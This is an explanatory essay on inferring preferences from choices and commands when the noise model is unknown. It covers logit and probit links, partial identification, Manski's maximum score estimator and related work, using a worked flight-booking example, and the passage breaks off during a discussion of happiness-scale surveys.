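# Can preferences be identified from commands when the noise model is unknown?

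## How a preference is inferred from a command

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do or say. Economists have long inferred preferences from purchases, jobs and journeys to work. Researchers in artificial intelligence do something very similar, which they call reward inference. They use demonstrations, comparisons or instructions to estimate a reward function, a numerical statement of what someone wants, which a machine can then pursue in situations the person never mentioned. Rawat and Rust (2026) surveyed both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found that they had arrived at much the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16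 to 24 percent.

The evidence is imperfect in all of these cases because people misread prices, press the wrong button, change their minds, or say something that is only close to what they mean. Inferring preferences from behaviour therefore requires a model of how people err. In practice, analysts mostly assume one. Econometricians have studied how much can be learned about preferences without that assumption since the 1970s, and the same question now arises in reward inference.

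### A command as a choice

Suppose a user tells a booking assistant, "take the cheaper flight". This is an instruction about one booking, but it is also evidence about her preferences, because she could have said "take the faster one" instead. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed interpreting every kind of human feedback to a machine this way, as a roughly rational choice from a set of options that is often left implicit. Their method requires the choice set, meaning the options the person actually chose between, and a "grounding function", which translates each option into something the machine would do. The translation is needed because rewards apply to the behaviour that follows from a sentence rather than to the sentence itself. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running. Switching it off makes it stop where it is,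 and leaving it on lets it do whatever it was about to do, so the robot can infer that the person prefers the first outcome.

In the flight example, grounding is easy because each command leads to one booking. The assistant can then use Bayes' rule to infer the preference from the command. Suppose the cheaper flight saves $10 but takes an hour longer, and the assistant initially considers it equally likely that an hour of the user's time is worth $5 or $25 to her. The cheaper flight is better for her only if the hour is worth $5. Suppose also that she would order the cheaper flight 62% of the time if the hour is worth $5 and 18% of the time if it is worth $25. Then the command "take the cheaper flight" raises the probability that the hour is worth $5 from 50% to about 77%. If she were far more erratic, and those rates were 51% and 46%, the same command would raise the probability only to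 about 53%.

Those percentages come from the noise model, not from the command, and the assistant's conclusion depends on them as much as on what the user said.

### Utility plus noise

The standard way to produce such percentages is the random utility model. Each option has a fixed value to the person, a random term is added to it, and the person picks the option with the highest sum. Write V(A) and V(B) for the values of two options and e(A) and e(B) for their random terms. The person picks A when

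V(A) + e(A) > V(B) + e(B),

which is the same as saying that e(B) − e(A) is smaller than V(A) − V(B). The probability of that event depends only on the difference in value:

P(A over B) = F(V(A) − V(B)).

The link function F turns a difference in value into a probability of choice. It is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two random terms. F never decreases, so raising A's value relative to B's never makes the person less likely to pick A. Most work on training language models from human preferences assumes that F is known. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) treats it as completely unknown because a wrong link can bias the inferred rewards.

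The model began in psychology, with Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Duncan Luce in 1959. The economist Daniel McFadden drew on both, as he recalled in Access Magazine, and in 1971 used the approach to model how people in Pittsburgh travelled. He shared the 2000 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) that he and the psychologists interpreted the noise differently. The psychologists treated choice itself as random, while McFadden assumed that each person chooses deterministically and that the noise represents what the analyst does not know about the person and the options. The formula is the same under both interpretations, but they have different implications for an assistant. Correcting the user would help her if she ordered the faster flight because her attention slipped,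 but it would be a mistake if she ordered it because of an early meeting that the assistant didn't know about.

To get numbers out of the model, someone has to choose F. By far the most common choice is the logit. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the usual derivation: if the random terms are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, then

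P(A over B) = exp(βV(A)) / [exp(βV(A)) + exp(βV(B))],

with β equal to 1 when the Gumbel distribution has its standard spread. With more than two options, the bottom line has one term for each. Researchers in AI call the same formula Boltzmann rationality, or softmax, and for pairs of options the Bradley–Terry model. They call β the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the best option wins almost every time. The figures of 62% and 18% above are logit probabilities with β at 0.1 per dollar; 51% and 46% come from β at 0.01.

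Luce offered a reason to believe in the logit beyond its convenience, an axiom called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". It requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, uses a stronger version, in which the odds depend only on the difference in value. The odds of A against B, multiplied by the odds of B against C, must equal the odds of A against C. So the function that converts differences into odds has to turn sums into products, and among increasing functions only the exponential does that. But the argument needs a third option. With two, as Pitis notes, any increasing function of the difference satisfies the axiom. The argument therefore doesn't support the logit for a user who only ever chooses between a cheaper flight and a faster one. Pitis also offers the axioms as a standard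 for how an artificial agent ought to choose, so they need not describe how people choose.

Jeon and colleagues justify the formula differently, showing that it is the maximum-entropy, or least committal, distribution for a person whose choices fall short of the best option by a fixed amount on average. That makes it a sensible default when only this average shortfall is known. But it is not evidence about the actual shape of anyone's errors, and the shape matters. The main alternative, the probit, assumes normally distributed noise. If both models are scaled to give a 73% chance of choosing the better option when the values differ by one unit, their predictions stay within a couple of percentage points of each other at three units. At five units, the logit user picks the worse option about once in 150 choices, and the probit user about once in a thousand.

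### What unlimited data would reveal

An assistant that has seen only three commands knows little about its user, and more commands would help. Other gaps in its knowledge would remain however many commands it saw. Econometricians use the concept of identification to distinguish the two problems. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines identification in terms of what unlimited data of the available kind would reveal. For commands, this is the true probability of each command in each situation on record. Two values of an unknown quantity are observationally equivalent if both are compatible with everything such data would reveal. The identified set contains every value that is observationally equivalent to the true one under the analyst's assumptions. The quantity is point identified if this set has a single member, and partially identified if the data rule out some values but leave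 more than one.

In one of Lewbel's examples, an economist knows the average share of their budgets that households spend on food and wants to know the average share they spend on clothing. If food takes 30%, clothing takes between 0 and 70%. Surveying a million more households about food would give a more precise estimate of the food share but wouldn't narrow the range for clothing. To narrow it, the economist would have to ask households about something else or make a further assumption.

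The same distinction applies to the flights. If an assistant estimates from 20 orders that its user takes the cheaper flight 30% of the time, the standard error is about ten percentage points. With 2,000 orders it falls to about one, so the problem is a shortage of data. But if two different values for an hour of the user's time both imply exactly 30%, more orders in the same situation can't distinguish them, because they only measure that probability more precisely. Orders in a new situation, with a different saving, might distinguish them.

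Assumptions also shrink the identified set, without any new observations. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, ranks them by credibility. Some are based on theory or on how the data came about, such as the assumption that people tend to choose what they prefer. Others make a problem tractable or an answer precise, and she puts assumptions about functional forms and distributions in this less credible group. The logit belongs there. In 1950, Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl warned against specifying a model so that it would identify the quantity of interest. Molinari recommends starting from the data with as few assumptions as possible, adding the rest step by step, and reporting how each one changes the identified set. An analyst who starts with the logit gets a single number without learning how much it depends on that assumption.

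### The zero and the unit of utility

Even in the best case, choices alone cannot identify the zero point or the scale of utility. Adding 100 to the value of every option leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the choices stay the same. Doubling every value and the noise also leaves the choices the same. Analysts therefore fix both the zero point and the scale by convention. For the zero point, they usually pick a reference option and give it the value 0. Zeng and colleagues note that a set of comparisons generally has no unique best-fitting reward function, but does once the reward of a reference option is known. For the scale, analysts fix the spread of the noise or the weight on some measurable quantity. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a review of research on school assignment, sets the weight on distance to −1, so the estimates show how far a student would travel for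 a better school.

The choice of scale does not affect how a person's options are ranked or the rate at which they trade one good for another. But choices do not reveal the strength of a preference, because β and the values appear in the logit formula only as a product. A person with mild preferences and little noise can therefore have the same choice probabilities as a person with strong preferences and more noise. An assistant settling a disagreement between these two people could not tell from their choices which of them cared more.

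Lewbel adds that a convention can be chosen freely only if the quantity of interest does not depend on it. In his example, willingness to pay, the answer must be in money, so the analyst must measure utility in dollars. Any other scale would give a wrong figure. The flight example is of this type.

### The price of an hour

Suppose the user's utility from a flight falls by *a* for every dollar of the fare and by *b* for every hour of travel. If the cheaper flight saves *s* dollars and takes one hour longer, its utility advantage over the faster flight is *as* − *b*, which equals *a*(*s* − *h*) with *h* = *b*/*a*. The unknown is *h*, the dollar value of an hour of the user's time. Because *h* is a ratio, it does not depend on the arbitrary unit of utility. The cheaper flight's advantage in dollars is *s* − *h*, and the factor *a* becomes part of the link function F.

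The assistant has seen the user choose in two situations, many times over:

| The cheaper flight saves | It takes longer by | The user orders it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 hour | 30% of the time |
| $30 | 1 hour | 90% of the time |

Take these percentages as exact, so that any doubt that remains is a matter of identification and not of sample size. In the terms of the random utility model,

F(10 − *h*) = 0.3 and F(30 − *h*) = 0.9.

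Someone who knew F could calculate *h* from either equation and use the other as a check. Without F, there are two equations for one number and an entire curve, and the data fix the height of that curve at only two points, whose positions depend on *h* itself. Assuming that the user is equally likely to order either flight when they are equally good for her is also substantive, because she may have a constant lean towards one of them. Such a lean does not cancel, as a constant added to the value of both flights would, and in the data it looks exactly like a different value of the hour.

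The noise may vary as well as having an unknown shape. If the user is more careless about small savings than about large ones, the 30% and the 90% come from two different link functions. The equations also assume that she compared both flights every time. If she saw only the first result, the assistant can learn nothing about *h* from her order for the faster flight. Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing an implicit choice set wrongly can worsen the inference about the reward.

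Her orders may also be parts of a plan. She might take the faster flight today because it earns her status with an airline she means to use all next year. Several reward functions can rationalise the same sequence of actions, which Rawat and Rust list among the problems their two fields share. Some errors also do not average out. Someone who always underrates the strain of an extra hour of travel will consistently order the cheaper flight too often. In the theory of reward learning, a planner is the function that maps a person's reward function to their behaviour, including all their rationality and bias. When the planner is unknown, the same orders fit many different reward functions.

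Finally, the user gave her command in words, and she could have got the same seat with a phrase other than "take the cheaper flight". *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) points out that a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight", when "the expensive flight" would have picked out the same one, has revealed what matters to her. She may also just have used the most convenient label. Lin and colleagues had pairs of people play a booking game in which one player received preferences as exact numbers and had to convey them to the other in words. Even the players who tried to describe as much as they could left it unclear how they would trade one feature of a flight against another.

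## Choices whose noise has an unknown distribution

An assistant that knows the link function can read its user's values straight off her choice probabilities. Since P(A over B) = F(V(A) − V(B)), applying the inverse of F to both sides gives

V(A) − V(B) = F⁻¹(P(A over B)).

For the logit with β = 1, this inverse is the logarithm of the odds. A user who orders the cheaper flight 30% of the time values it 0.85 units less than the faster one, because ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. If she orders it 90% of the time, she values it 2.20 units more. The inversion also works for menus with more than two options. Steven Berry proved in 1994 that for any given joint distribution of the random terms, exactly one set of average utilities reproduces the choice probabilities, once the zero point is set. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok contrast Berry's result with one of their own, described below, in *On the Empirical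 Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2007).

However, inversion produces utilities from any link, including a wrong one, and an analyst can't tell from a single set of choice probabilities that the link is wrong.

### The flight example under four links

In the flight example, the user orders the cheaper flight 30% of the time at a $10 saving and 90% of the time at a $30 saving, for one extra hour of travel. Suppose the assistant knows the shape of the noise but not its spread. Then F(x) = G(*a*x), where G is the standard version of the link and *a* converts dollars into units of noise. Write q(p) for the point at which G reaches the probability p. The two observations become

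*a*(10 − *h*) = q(0.3) and *a*(30 − *h*) = q(0.9).

Subtracting one from the other eliminates *h* and gives *a* = [q(0.9) − q(0.3)]/20. Putting this back into the equation for the $10 saving gives

*h* = 10 − 20 × q(0.3)/[q(0.9) − q(0.3)].

For the logit, q(0.3) is −0.847 and q(0.9) is 2.197, so an hour of the user's time is worth $15.57. Other links give other answers:

| Link | q(0.3) | q(0.9) | Value of an hour | Predicted share ordering the cheaper flight at a $20 saving |
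|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −0.200 | 0.400 | $16.67 | 60% |
| Probit | −0.524 | 1.282 | $15.81 | 65% |
| Logit | −0.847 | 2.197 | $15.57 | 66% |
| Cauchy | −0.727 | 3.078 | $13.82 | 78% |

The uniform link is a straight line between 0 and 1. The Cauchy link comes from a bell-shaped distribution with tails so heavy that it has no mean. The tails explain the order of the answers. The value of the hour is the saving at which the user would be equally likely to order either flight. It divides the $20 between the two observations in the ratio of the link's distance from 50% down to 30% to its distance from 50% up to 90%. The upward distance is twice the downward one under the uniform link and more than four times as long under the Cauchy link, so the Cauchy link puts the value of the hour closer to $10.

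All four links fit the data perfectly, because two observations are just enough to solve for *h* and *a*. A third situation, with a $20 saving, would help tell them apart. About a hundred orders would usually be enough to distinguish the uniform link from the Cauchy. The gap between the logit and probit predictions reaches two standard errors only at about 4,000 orders, but their estimates for the hour differ by just 24 cents, so in this example it hardly matters which of the two is right.

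### Giving up the shape

Trying a few familiar link functions doesn't show how much the answer could change, because there are infinitely many others. It is better to start from a weak assumption and then add more, as Molinari recommends.

Suppose the assistant knows only that the median of the noise is zero. Then the user is equally likely to order either flight when they are equally good for her, so F(0) = 0.5. She orders the cheaper flight less than half the time when it saves $10. Since F never decreases, 10 − *h* must be negative, so *h* is more than $10. She orders it more than half the time when it saves $30, so 30 − *h* is positive and *h* is less than $30.

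The data place the value of an hour, *h*, between $10 and $30 but can't narrow it further. For any *h* in that range, one can draw a rising curve that passes through 0.3 at 10 − *h*, 0.5 at zero and 0.9 at 30 − *h*. Every such curve is the link function of some noise distribution, so a value of $11 fits the data exactly as well as a value of $29.

Now suppose the noise is also symmetric and has the same distribution in both situations. By symmetry, F(10 − *h*) = 0.3 implies F(*h* − 10) = 0.7. Since F(30 − *h*) = 0.9 and F never decreases, *h* − 10 must be less than 30 − *h*, so *h* is less than $20.

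Suppose finally that the noise has a single peak, so that small errors are more common than large ones, or at least no rarer. The link then never gets steeper as it moves away from zero. Going from 70% to 90% must therefore take at least as many dollars as going from 50% to 70%:

(30 − *h*) − (*h* − 10) ≥ *h* − 10, so *h* ≤ 50/3 ≈ 16.67.

The uniform link gives exactly this upper limit. The lower limit of $10 can't be raised, because noise with heavy enough tails can bring *h* arbitrarily close to it. The range is still useful. If tomorrow's cheaper flight saves $18 and takes an hour longer, it is the better flight for this user under every symmetric, single-peaked noise distribution, so the assistant can book it without choosing a link.

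### Why the median might be zero

Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, justifies the median restriction on the grounds that the two options' random terms are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some correlated draws. The difference between exchangeable terms is symmetric around zero, so its median is zero.

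Limited attention can move the threshold away from 50%. If the user fails to notice the cheaper flight one time in ten and otherwise compares both, she orders it 45% of the time when the flights are equally good, so the assistant should compare her choices with 45%. In this example the correction doesn't change the range, provided that her attention doesn't depend on the size of the saving. She orders the cheaper flight 90% of the time at $30, so she can't miss it more than one time in ten. She orders the faster one 70% of the time at $10, so she can't miss that more than three times in ten. These limits keep the threshold between 45% and 65%. She orders the cheaper flight more often than that at $30 and less often at $10, so the range is still $10 to $30.

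A constant lean towards one flight is a bigger problem, because it shifts the range directly. *Binary Response with Bounded Median Dependence* (Tang, 2008) studies the case where the analyst knows only bounds on the median of the noise. If the user's lean is worth at most $3 in either direction, then an hour of her time is worth between $7 and $33.

### Noise that can explain anything

Assuming that the noise is zero *on average* does not, on its own, rule out any possible preferences, even though it sounds almost the same as assuming a median of zero.

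Quantal response equilibrium is a model of strategic games that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player adds a random term to the payoff of every action and picks the action with the highest total, while correctly anticipating how often the other players will take each of their actions. The model fitted laboratory behaviour so well that in 2004 Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong recommended that it replace Nash equilibrium, in which nobody errs, as the standard benchmark. Haile and colleagues proved that in any single game with finitely many players and actions, the model can fit every pattern of behaviour in which each action has some chance of being played. This holds even if the random terms must have mean zero and be independent across actions, or if they must all have the same distribution but may be correlated.

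The flight example illustrates the proof, which covers a single person choosing alone. Suppose an hour is worth only $5 to the user. The cheaper flight, which saves $10, is then better for her by $5, yet she orders the faster one 70% of the time. Noise that affects only the faster flight can explain this, if it adds $6 to that flight's apparent value with probability 0.7 and subtracts $14 with probability 0.3. The noise averages zero (0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 14 = 0). She orders the faster flight whenever the noise adds $6, because that outweighs the $5 difference, and this happens 70% of the time. A similar construction works if the hour is worth $50 or any other amount.

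The median of this noise is $6, so the median restriction would exclude it. Assuming independent random terms with a common distribution would exclude it too, because such terms are exchangeable. Independence alone or a common distribution alone permits any behaviour in a single situation, but together they require a player in a game to choose better actions more often than worse ones. The logit version is much stricter. Haile and colleagues note that for a player with three actions, it typically confines the possible behaviour to a curve.

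They concluded that a good fit in one game is little evidence for the model without strong prior restrictions on the noise, however often the players repeat the game. To test the model, an analyst has to assume something about how the noise in one game relates to the noise in similar games. The same is true of commands. Orders at a $10 saving alone could never contradict the median restriction, but orders at two different savings could. If the user ordered the cheaper flight 90% of the time at $10 and 30% of the time at $30, her hour would have to be worth both less than $10 and more than $30. The identified set would be empty, and the assistant would know that its model was wrong. Komarova's *Binary choice models with discrete regressors* (2013) proposed several ways to deal with such empty sets.

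### The maximum score estimator

Charles Manski made the median restriction into a method of estimation in 1975 and extended it in 1985. In his model, the user orders the cheaper flight when

*as* − *bt* + U ≥ 0,

where *s* is the saving, *t* is the extra travel time in hours, and U is noise whose median is zero in every situation. Nothing else about U is restricted. Its shape and spread may differ from one situation to the next.

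The model predicts that the user will usually order the cheaper flight when *as* − *bt* is positive and the faster one when it is negative. Manski's estimator picks the coefficients that predict the most observed choices correctly, which is why he called it maximum score. Suppose the two situations in the example come up equally often. If an hour is valued at less than $10, the model predicts the cheaper flight every time and is right in 60% of cases. If it is valued at more than $30, the model predicts the faster flight every time and is right in 40%. For any value in between, the model predicts the faster flight at $10 and the cheaper one at $30, and is right in 80%. The score is the same throughout this range, as it should be, since the median restriction gives no reason to prefer one value in it to another.

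In *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*, Rosen and Ura (2024) show that choosing the value of the hour that predicts the most choices correctly amounts to maximum likelihood. They give each candidate value the most favourable noise that the median restriction allows. A choice that agrees with the candidate's prediction can then have probability 1, but a choice that goes against it can have probability at most 1/2. The likelihood of the data is therefore 1/2 raised to the number of wrong predictions, so the candidate with the fewest wrong predictions has the highest likelihood.

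Manski proved that the coefficients are point identified up to scale if the situations meet two conditions. First, the explanatory variables must vary separately (a rank condition). If every extra hour came with exactly $20 of savings, the assistant could learn only whether an hour is worth more or less than $20. Second, at least one variable must vary continuously over a wide enough range, whatever the values of the others. With fares that vary this way, the assistant could find the saving at which the user orders the slower, cheaper option half the time. If that option takes one hour longer, that saving is the value of the hour.

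Even then, the estimator converges slowly. Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard showed in 1990 that its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations rather than the square root. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose there are *n* orders and a candidate value of the hour is wrong by *d* dollars. Its predictions differ from those of the true value only for orders with savings inside that gap, and the number of these is proportional to *nd*. The user is close to indifferent in these orders, so predicting the wrong flight reduces accuracy by only about *d* per order, or *nd*² in total. Chance variation in the same orders is about the square root of *nd*. The error is detectable only when *nd*² exceeds this variation, which happens when *d* is larger than about *n* to the power −1/3. Making the estimate ten times as precise therefore takes a thousand times as many orders, where a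 logit with the correct link would need a hundred times as many.

In 1992 Joel Horowitz replaced the sharp count of right and wrong predictions with a smooth function. The function has to get steeper as the sample size *n* grows, because with a fixed function the estimator would converge to the wrong answer, as he explained in *The ET Interview* (2024). The smoothed estimator converges faster and has an approximately normal distribution in large samples, but it requires the noise distribution to vary smoothly with the options. If the distribution has *k* degrees of smoothness, the error can shrink at the rate *n*^(−*k*/(2*k* + 1)). The exponent is −2/5 for *k* = 2, and it approaches but never reaches the −1/2 of standard methods. Patra, Seijo and Sen (2018), in *A consistent bootstrap procedure for the maximum score estimator*, add that smoothing introduces a bias, and that the usual corrections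 work badly when the spread of the noise varies or the noise has several peaks.

### Confidence intervals without a link

The uncertainty of a maximum score estimate is also difficult to measure. The usual method, the bootstrap, repeats the estimation on samples redrawn from the data, but Jason Abrevaya and Jian Huang showed in 2005 that it fails for this estimator. Patra and colleagues repair it by redrawing the choices from a smoothed estimate of the choice probabilities. Other researchers use smaller subsamples or modify the criterion. *Continuity of the Distribution Function of the argmax of a Gaussian Process* (2025) provides a mathematical result that supports a range of these procedures, and *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses sample splitting.

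Orders may also share influences along several dimensions, as when many users book flights on the same routes. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) shows that the estimator then has a normal distribution in large samples. The cube-root behaviour returns in a special case with two dimensions, when the shared influences drop out of the leading terms.

All of these methods rely on large samples, but Rosen and Ura's test is valid at any sample size. If a candidate value of the hour is true, then in every situation the flight that is better at that value has at least a 50% chance of being ordered. The orders should therefore contradict the candidate no more than fair coin flips would. The test simulates coin flips for the situations in the data and rejects the candidate if the actual orders contradict it more than the simulated flips usually do. It doesn't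 need a continuous variable or point identification.

They applied the test to a classic survey of commuters in the Washington, D.C. area, which records whether 842 people drove to work or took public transport, and the differences in cost and travel time. They analysed households with no car, one car and two cars separately. At the 90% confidence level, they couldn't establish the sign of the effect of cost or of either kind of travel time in any group. For households with one car, the values with the highest score all had the expected sign for cost, but the confidence interval included zero. Nobody seriously doubts that a higher cost of public transport makes people more likely to drive, yet with the full sample the best score was 0.906 under that assumption and 0.899 under the opposite one. The result shows how much of the apparent precision in ordinary estimates of travel preferences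 can come from the assumed link.

### When the situations are few

The conditions for point identification describe an ideal population of situations. Any actual record contains finitely many situations, and its variables often take only a few values, such as one stop or two. Komarova (2013) derived the exact bounds that the median restriction gives in this case, using a recursive procedure that also shows how the bounds behave as the values of one variable become more closely spaced. One can find the bounds by hand in a small problem like the flight example. For larger problems, *An Adversarial Approach to Identification* (2024) writes the median restriction as linear constraints, which a computer can handle.

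With few situations, maximum score can also fail in a way that more data won't fix. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2022), in *On Optimal Set Estimation for Partially Identified Binary Choice Models*, analysed a design with the same structure as the flight example: one explanatory variable with two values, and one unknown. Suppose the user has exactly a 50% chance of ordering the cheaper flight at a $10 saving, and mostly orders it at $30. If the link is strictly increasing around zero, her hour must be worth exactly $10. But the share of orders at $10 in a sample will usually be slightly above or below half. If it is above, the maximum score estimate is every value up to $10. If it is below, the estimate is every value from $10 to $30. Each happens about half the time, however large the sample, so the estimate never converges to $10.

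An exact 50% matters because it means indifference, and indifferent people are often the ones a policy is meant to move. A later version of the paper, *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2022, revised 2026), makes this point and proposes keeping only the values that the estimator would include in clearly more than half of all samples, for instance 75%, and counting the endpoints of each range. In the flight example only $10 belongs to both ranges, so the method recovers the right answer. It approximates the repeated samples by drawing many smaller samples from the data. The paper applies the method to the 2019 British general election, to see whether a strong Leave vote in the Brexit referendum had made Labour less likely to hold a constituency. The method gave a smaller set of possible effects than maximum score did.

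### Noise that is independent of the options

The median restriction allows the noise distribution to differ between situations. A stronger assumption is that the distribution is the same whatever the fares and travel times, though it can still be unknown.

What this adds is the ability to compare situations with each other, and not just with the 50% mark. Suppose the assistant observes the user in a third situation, in which the cheaper flight saves $26 and takes two hours longer, and she again orders it 30% of the time. With the median restriction alone, this shows that 26 − 2*h* is negative, so an hour is worth more than $13. But if the noise is the same in both situations and the link is strictly increasing, equal probabilities mean equal differences in value:

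10 − *h* = 26 − 2*h*, so *h* = 16.

The value of the hour is now point identified, although the assistant still doesn't know the link. The median of the noise doesn't need to be zero either, because any constant lean the user has towards the faster flight appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. Varying the travel time therefore separates such a lean from the value of the hour, which was not possible with the original two situations.

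Exact ties like this are rare, but unequal probabilities are also informative. If the user ordered the cheaper flight 40% of the time in the new situation, 26 − 2*h* would have to exceed 10 − *h*, so the hour would be worth less than $16. Aaron Han's 1987 estimator uses such comparisons to find coefficients that rank the situations in the same order as the choices do. Stephen Cosslett had proposed in 1983 to estimate the coefficients together with the link, which could be any increasing function. In 1993, Roger Klein and Richard Spady required only that the choice probability depend on the options through a single index, such as *as* − *bt*. The error of Han's estimator and of Klein and Spady's shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it would if the link were known. Rosa Matzkin showed in 1992 that utility need not even be linear. If the noise is independent and utility satisfies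 restrictions such as concavity and homogeneity, both the utility function and the noise distribution can be recovered.

Independence also helps with prediction. Once the assistant knows that the user values an hour at $16, each saving it observes gives it another point on the link, and it can predict how often she would order a flight she has never been offered. Under the median restriction, it can predict only which flight she would order more often.

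But independence can't make up for a lack of variation. In the original data, both cheaper flights take one hour longer. Adding independence to the median restriction leaves the range at $10 to $30, because the curves that established that range already used the same link for both situations. More generally, Khan and colleagues note that point identification still fails under independence when all the variables are discrete.

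The assumption is also easy to doubt, since people may well be more careful when more money is at stake. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Maximum Score Problem* (2024) makes the difference between the two assumptions precise by showing that the median restriction is observationally equivalent to a probit whose spread varies with the options in an unknown way. A value of $11 an hour fits the original data if the noise is normal with a standard deviation of $1.91 when the cheaper flight saves $10 and $14.83 when it saves $30. A value of $29 an hour fits if the two standard deviations are $36.23 and $0.78. Anyone who finds these standard deviations absurd has a reason to narrow the range of hourly values, but it comes from their beliefs about how the user errs, not from her orders.

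A wrong link sometimes does no harm. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, prove that maximising an ordinary logistic score recovers the coefficients up to scale, at the square-root rate, even if the noise isn't logistic. They require the choice probability to depend on a single index and to cross 50% where the index is zero. The variables describing the situations must also be distributed so that, given the true index, the expected value of any other weighted sum of them is proportional to that index. Jointly normal variables centred on zero satisfy this. An assistant can't control the distribution if it only watches its user book flights, but if it asks her about hypothetical pairs of flights, it could choose fares and times that meet the condition.

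### More than two options

With two options, a single threshold separates the cases where one is better from the cases where the other is. Manski showed in 1975 that a similar rule holds for more than two options if the random terms are independent draws from one distribution. The user then chooses one option more often than another exactly when it has the higher value. Later work extended the rule to exchangeable random terms.

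Without exchangeability the rule can fail. Suppose the user can choose between a cheaper flight and two faster flights on another airline that are equally good for her. Her noise is mostly passing moods about that airline, which affect both of its flights equally. She prefers the airline's flights to the cheaper one 60% of the time and then picks between them more or less at random. She therefore orders the cheaper flight most often, 40% of the time, compared with 30% for each faster flight. Yet if only one of the faster flights were available, she would choose it over the cheaper flight 60% of the time. With independent, identically distributed noise, the same order percentages would mean that the cheaper flight had the highest value.

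Komarova's 2026 paper shows that this problem is general. If the random terms need not be exchangeable and their distribution is unknown, there is in general no rule that recovers the correct ranking from choice probabilities under every possible distribution. When the distribution is fixed up to location and scale, she gives conditions under which the probabilities do determine the ranking, but the rule is usually nonlinear and depends on the distribution. An assistant therefore needs to know more about the noise in its user's choices when it offers her three flights than when it offers two, even if it only has to identify her favorite.

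## Noise that differs between people and situations

In the logit model, choices reveal only the product of a preference's strength and the rationality parameter β. If a user orders the cheaper of two flights 60% of the time, that product is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. She then prefers the cheaper flight by about $4 if β is 0.1 per dollar, but by about $41 if β is 0.01 per dollar.

An assistant that assumes the wrong amount of noise can infer that two users have different preferences when their preferences are the same. Suppose two users both value an hour of their time at $16, and each chooses between two flights, the cheaper of which takes one hour longer. One user compares flights carefully, with β at 0.1 per dollar, and the other books in a hurry, with β at 0.02. The assistant assumes that β is 0.1 for everyone.

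| | Careful user | Hurried user |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the cheaper flight at a $10 saving | 35% | 47% |
| Orders the cheaper flight at a $30 saving | 80% | 57% |
| Value of an hour inferred from the $10 orders | $16.00 | $11.20 |
| Value of an hour inferred from the $30 orders | $16.00 | $27.20 |

The extra noise moves both of the hurried user's percentages towards 50%, and the assistant mistakes this for near-indifference. From the orders at $30, it would conclude that she values her time far more than the careful user does, but from the orders at $10 it would conclude the opposite.

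In this case the assistant can correct the mistake, because no single value of the hour fits both of her percentages when β is 0.1. The logarithm of her odds rises from −0.12 to 0.28 as the saving grows by $20, so β must be 0.4/20 = 0.02, which means she values the hour at $16. This works because the assistant knows the fares. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses payments in the same way. A planner first estimates the product of each person's β and costs, then asks the person to compare two allocations that come with different payments. Since the planner knows the payments, it can infer β from the answers.

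The correction assumes that the hurried user is equally careless at both savings. If her β also changes with the saving, the maximum score estimator still works, but it would show only that she values an hour at between $10 and $30. Even if an assistant knew both users' β, it could not tell which would gain more from a $10 discount, because a dollar may matter more to one than to the other.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets both the reward and the spread of the noise vary from one response to another. Choices alone can't fix the scale of either, so the paper adds outside information about individual responses, called anchors. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each crowdworker a parameter β between −1 and 1. A worker with β = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with β = 0 answers at random, and one with β = −1 works against the model. The paper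 fixes the scale by convention, but reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Identifying the adversaries therefore requires an assumption from outside the data, such as that most workers mean well.

### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have argued about a closely related problem in surveys. The General Social Survey asks Americans whether they are "very happy, pretty happy, or not too happy". The usual analysis assumes that respondents choose an answer by comparing their underlying level of happiness with two thresholds. Bond and Lang (2019) argued in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that such answers can't rank the average happiness of two groups, even under the standard statistical models, unless happiness has exactly the same variance in both.

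Suppose the two groups answer as follows:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8% | 65% | 27% |
| Group B | 23% | 46% | 31% |

If happiness is normally distributed in each group and the thresholds are 0 and 1, these answers imply a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A, and a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8 in group B. Group A seems happier on average. But the answers only show which side of each threshold people are on, so any rescaling that keeps people in the same order fits equally well. For example, replacing each person's happiness H with exp(H), and the thresholds with 1 and 2.72, leaves every answer the same. The average of exp(H) is exp(mean + variance/2), which is 2.28 for group A and 2.51 for group B, so group B now seems happier on average. This happens because the new scale stretches differences at the top,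 where group B has more people.

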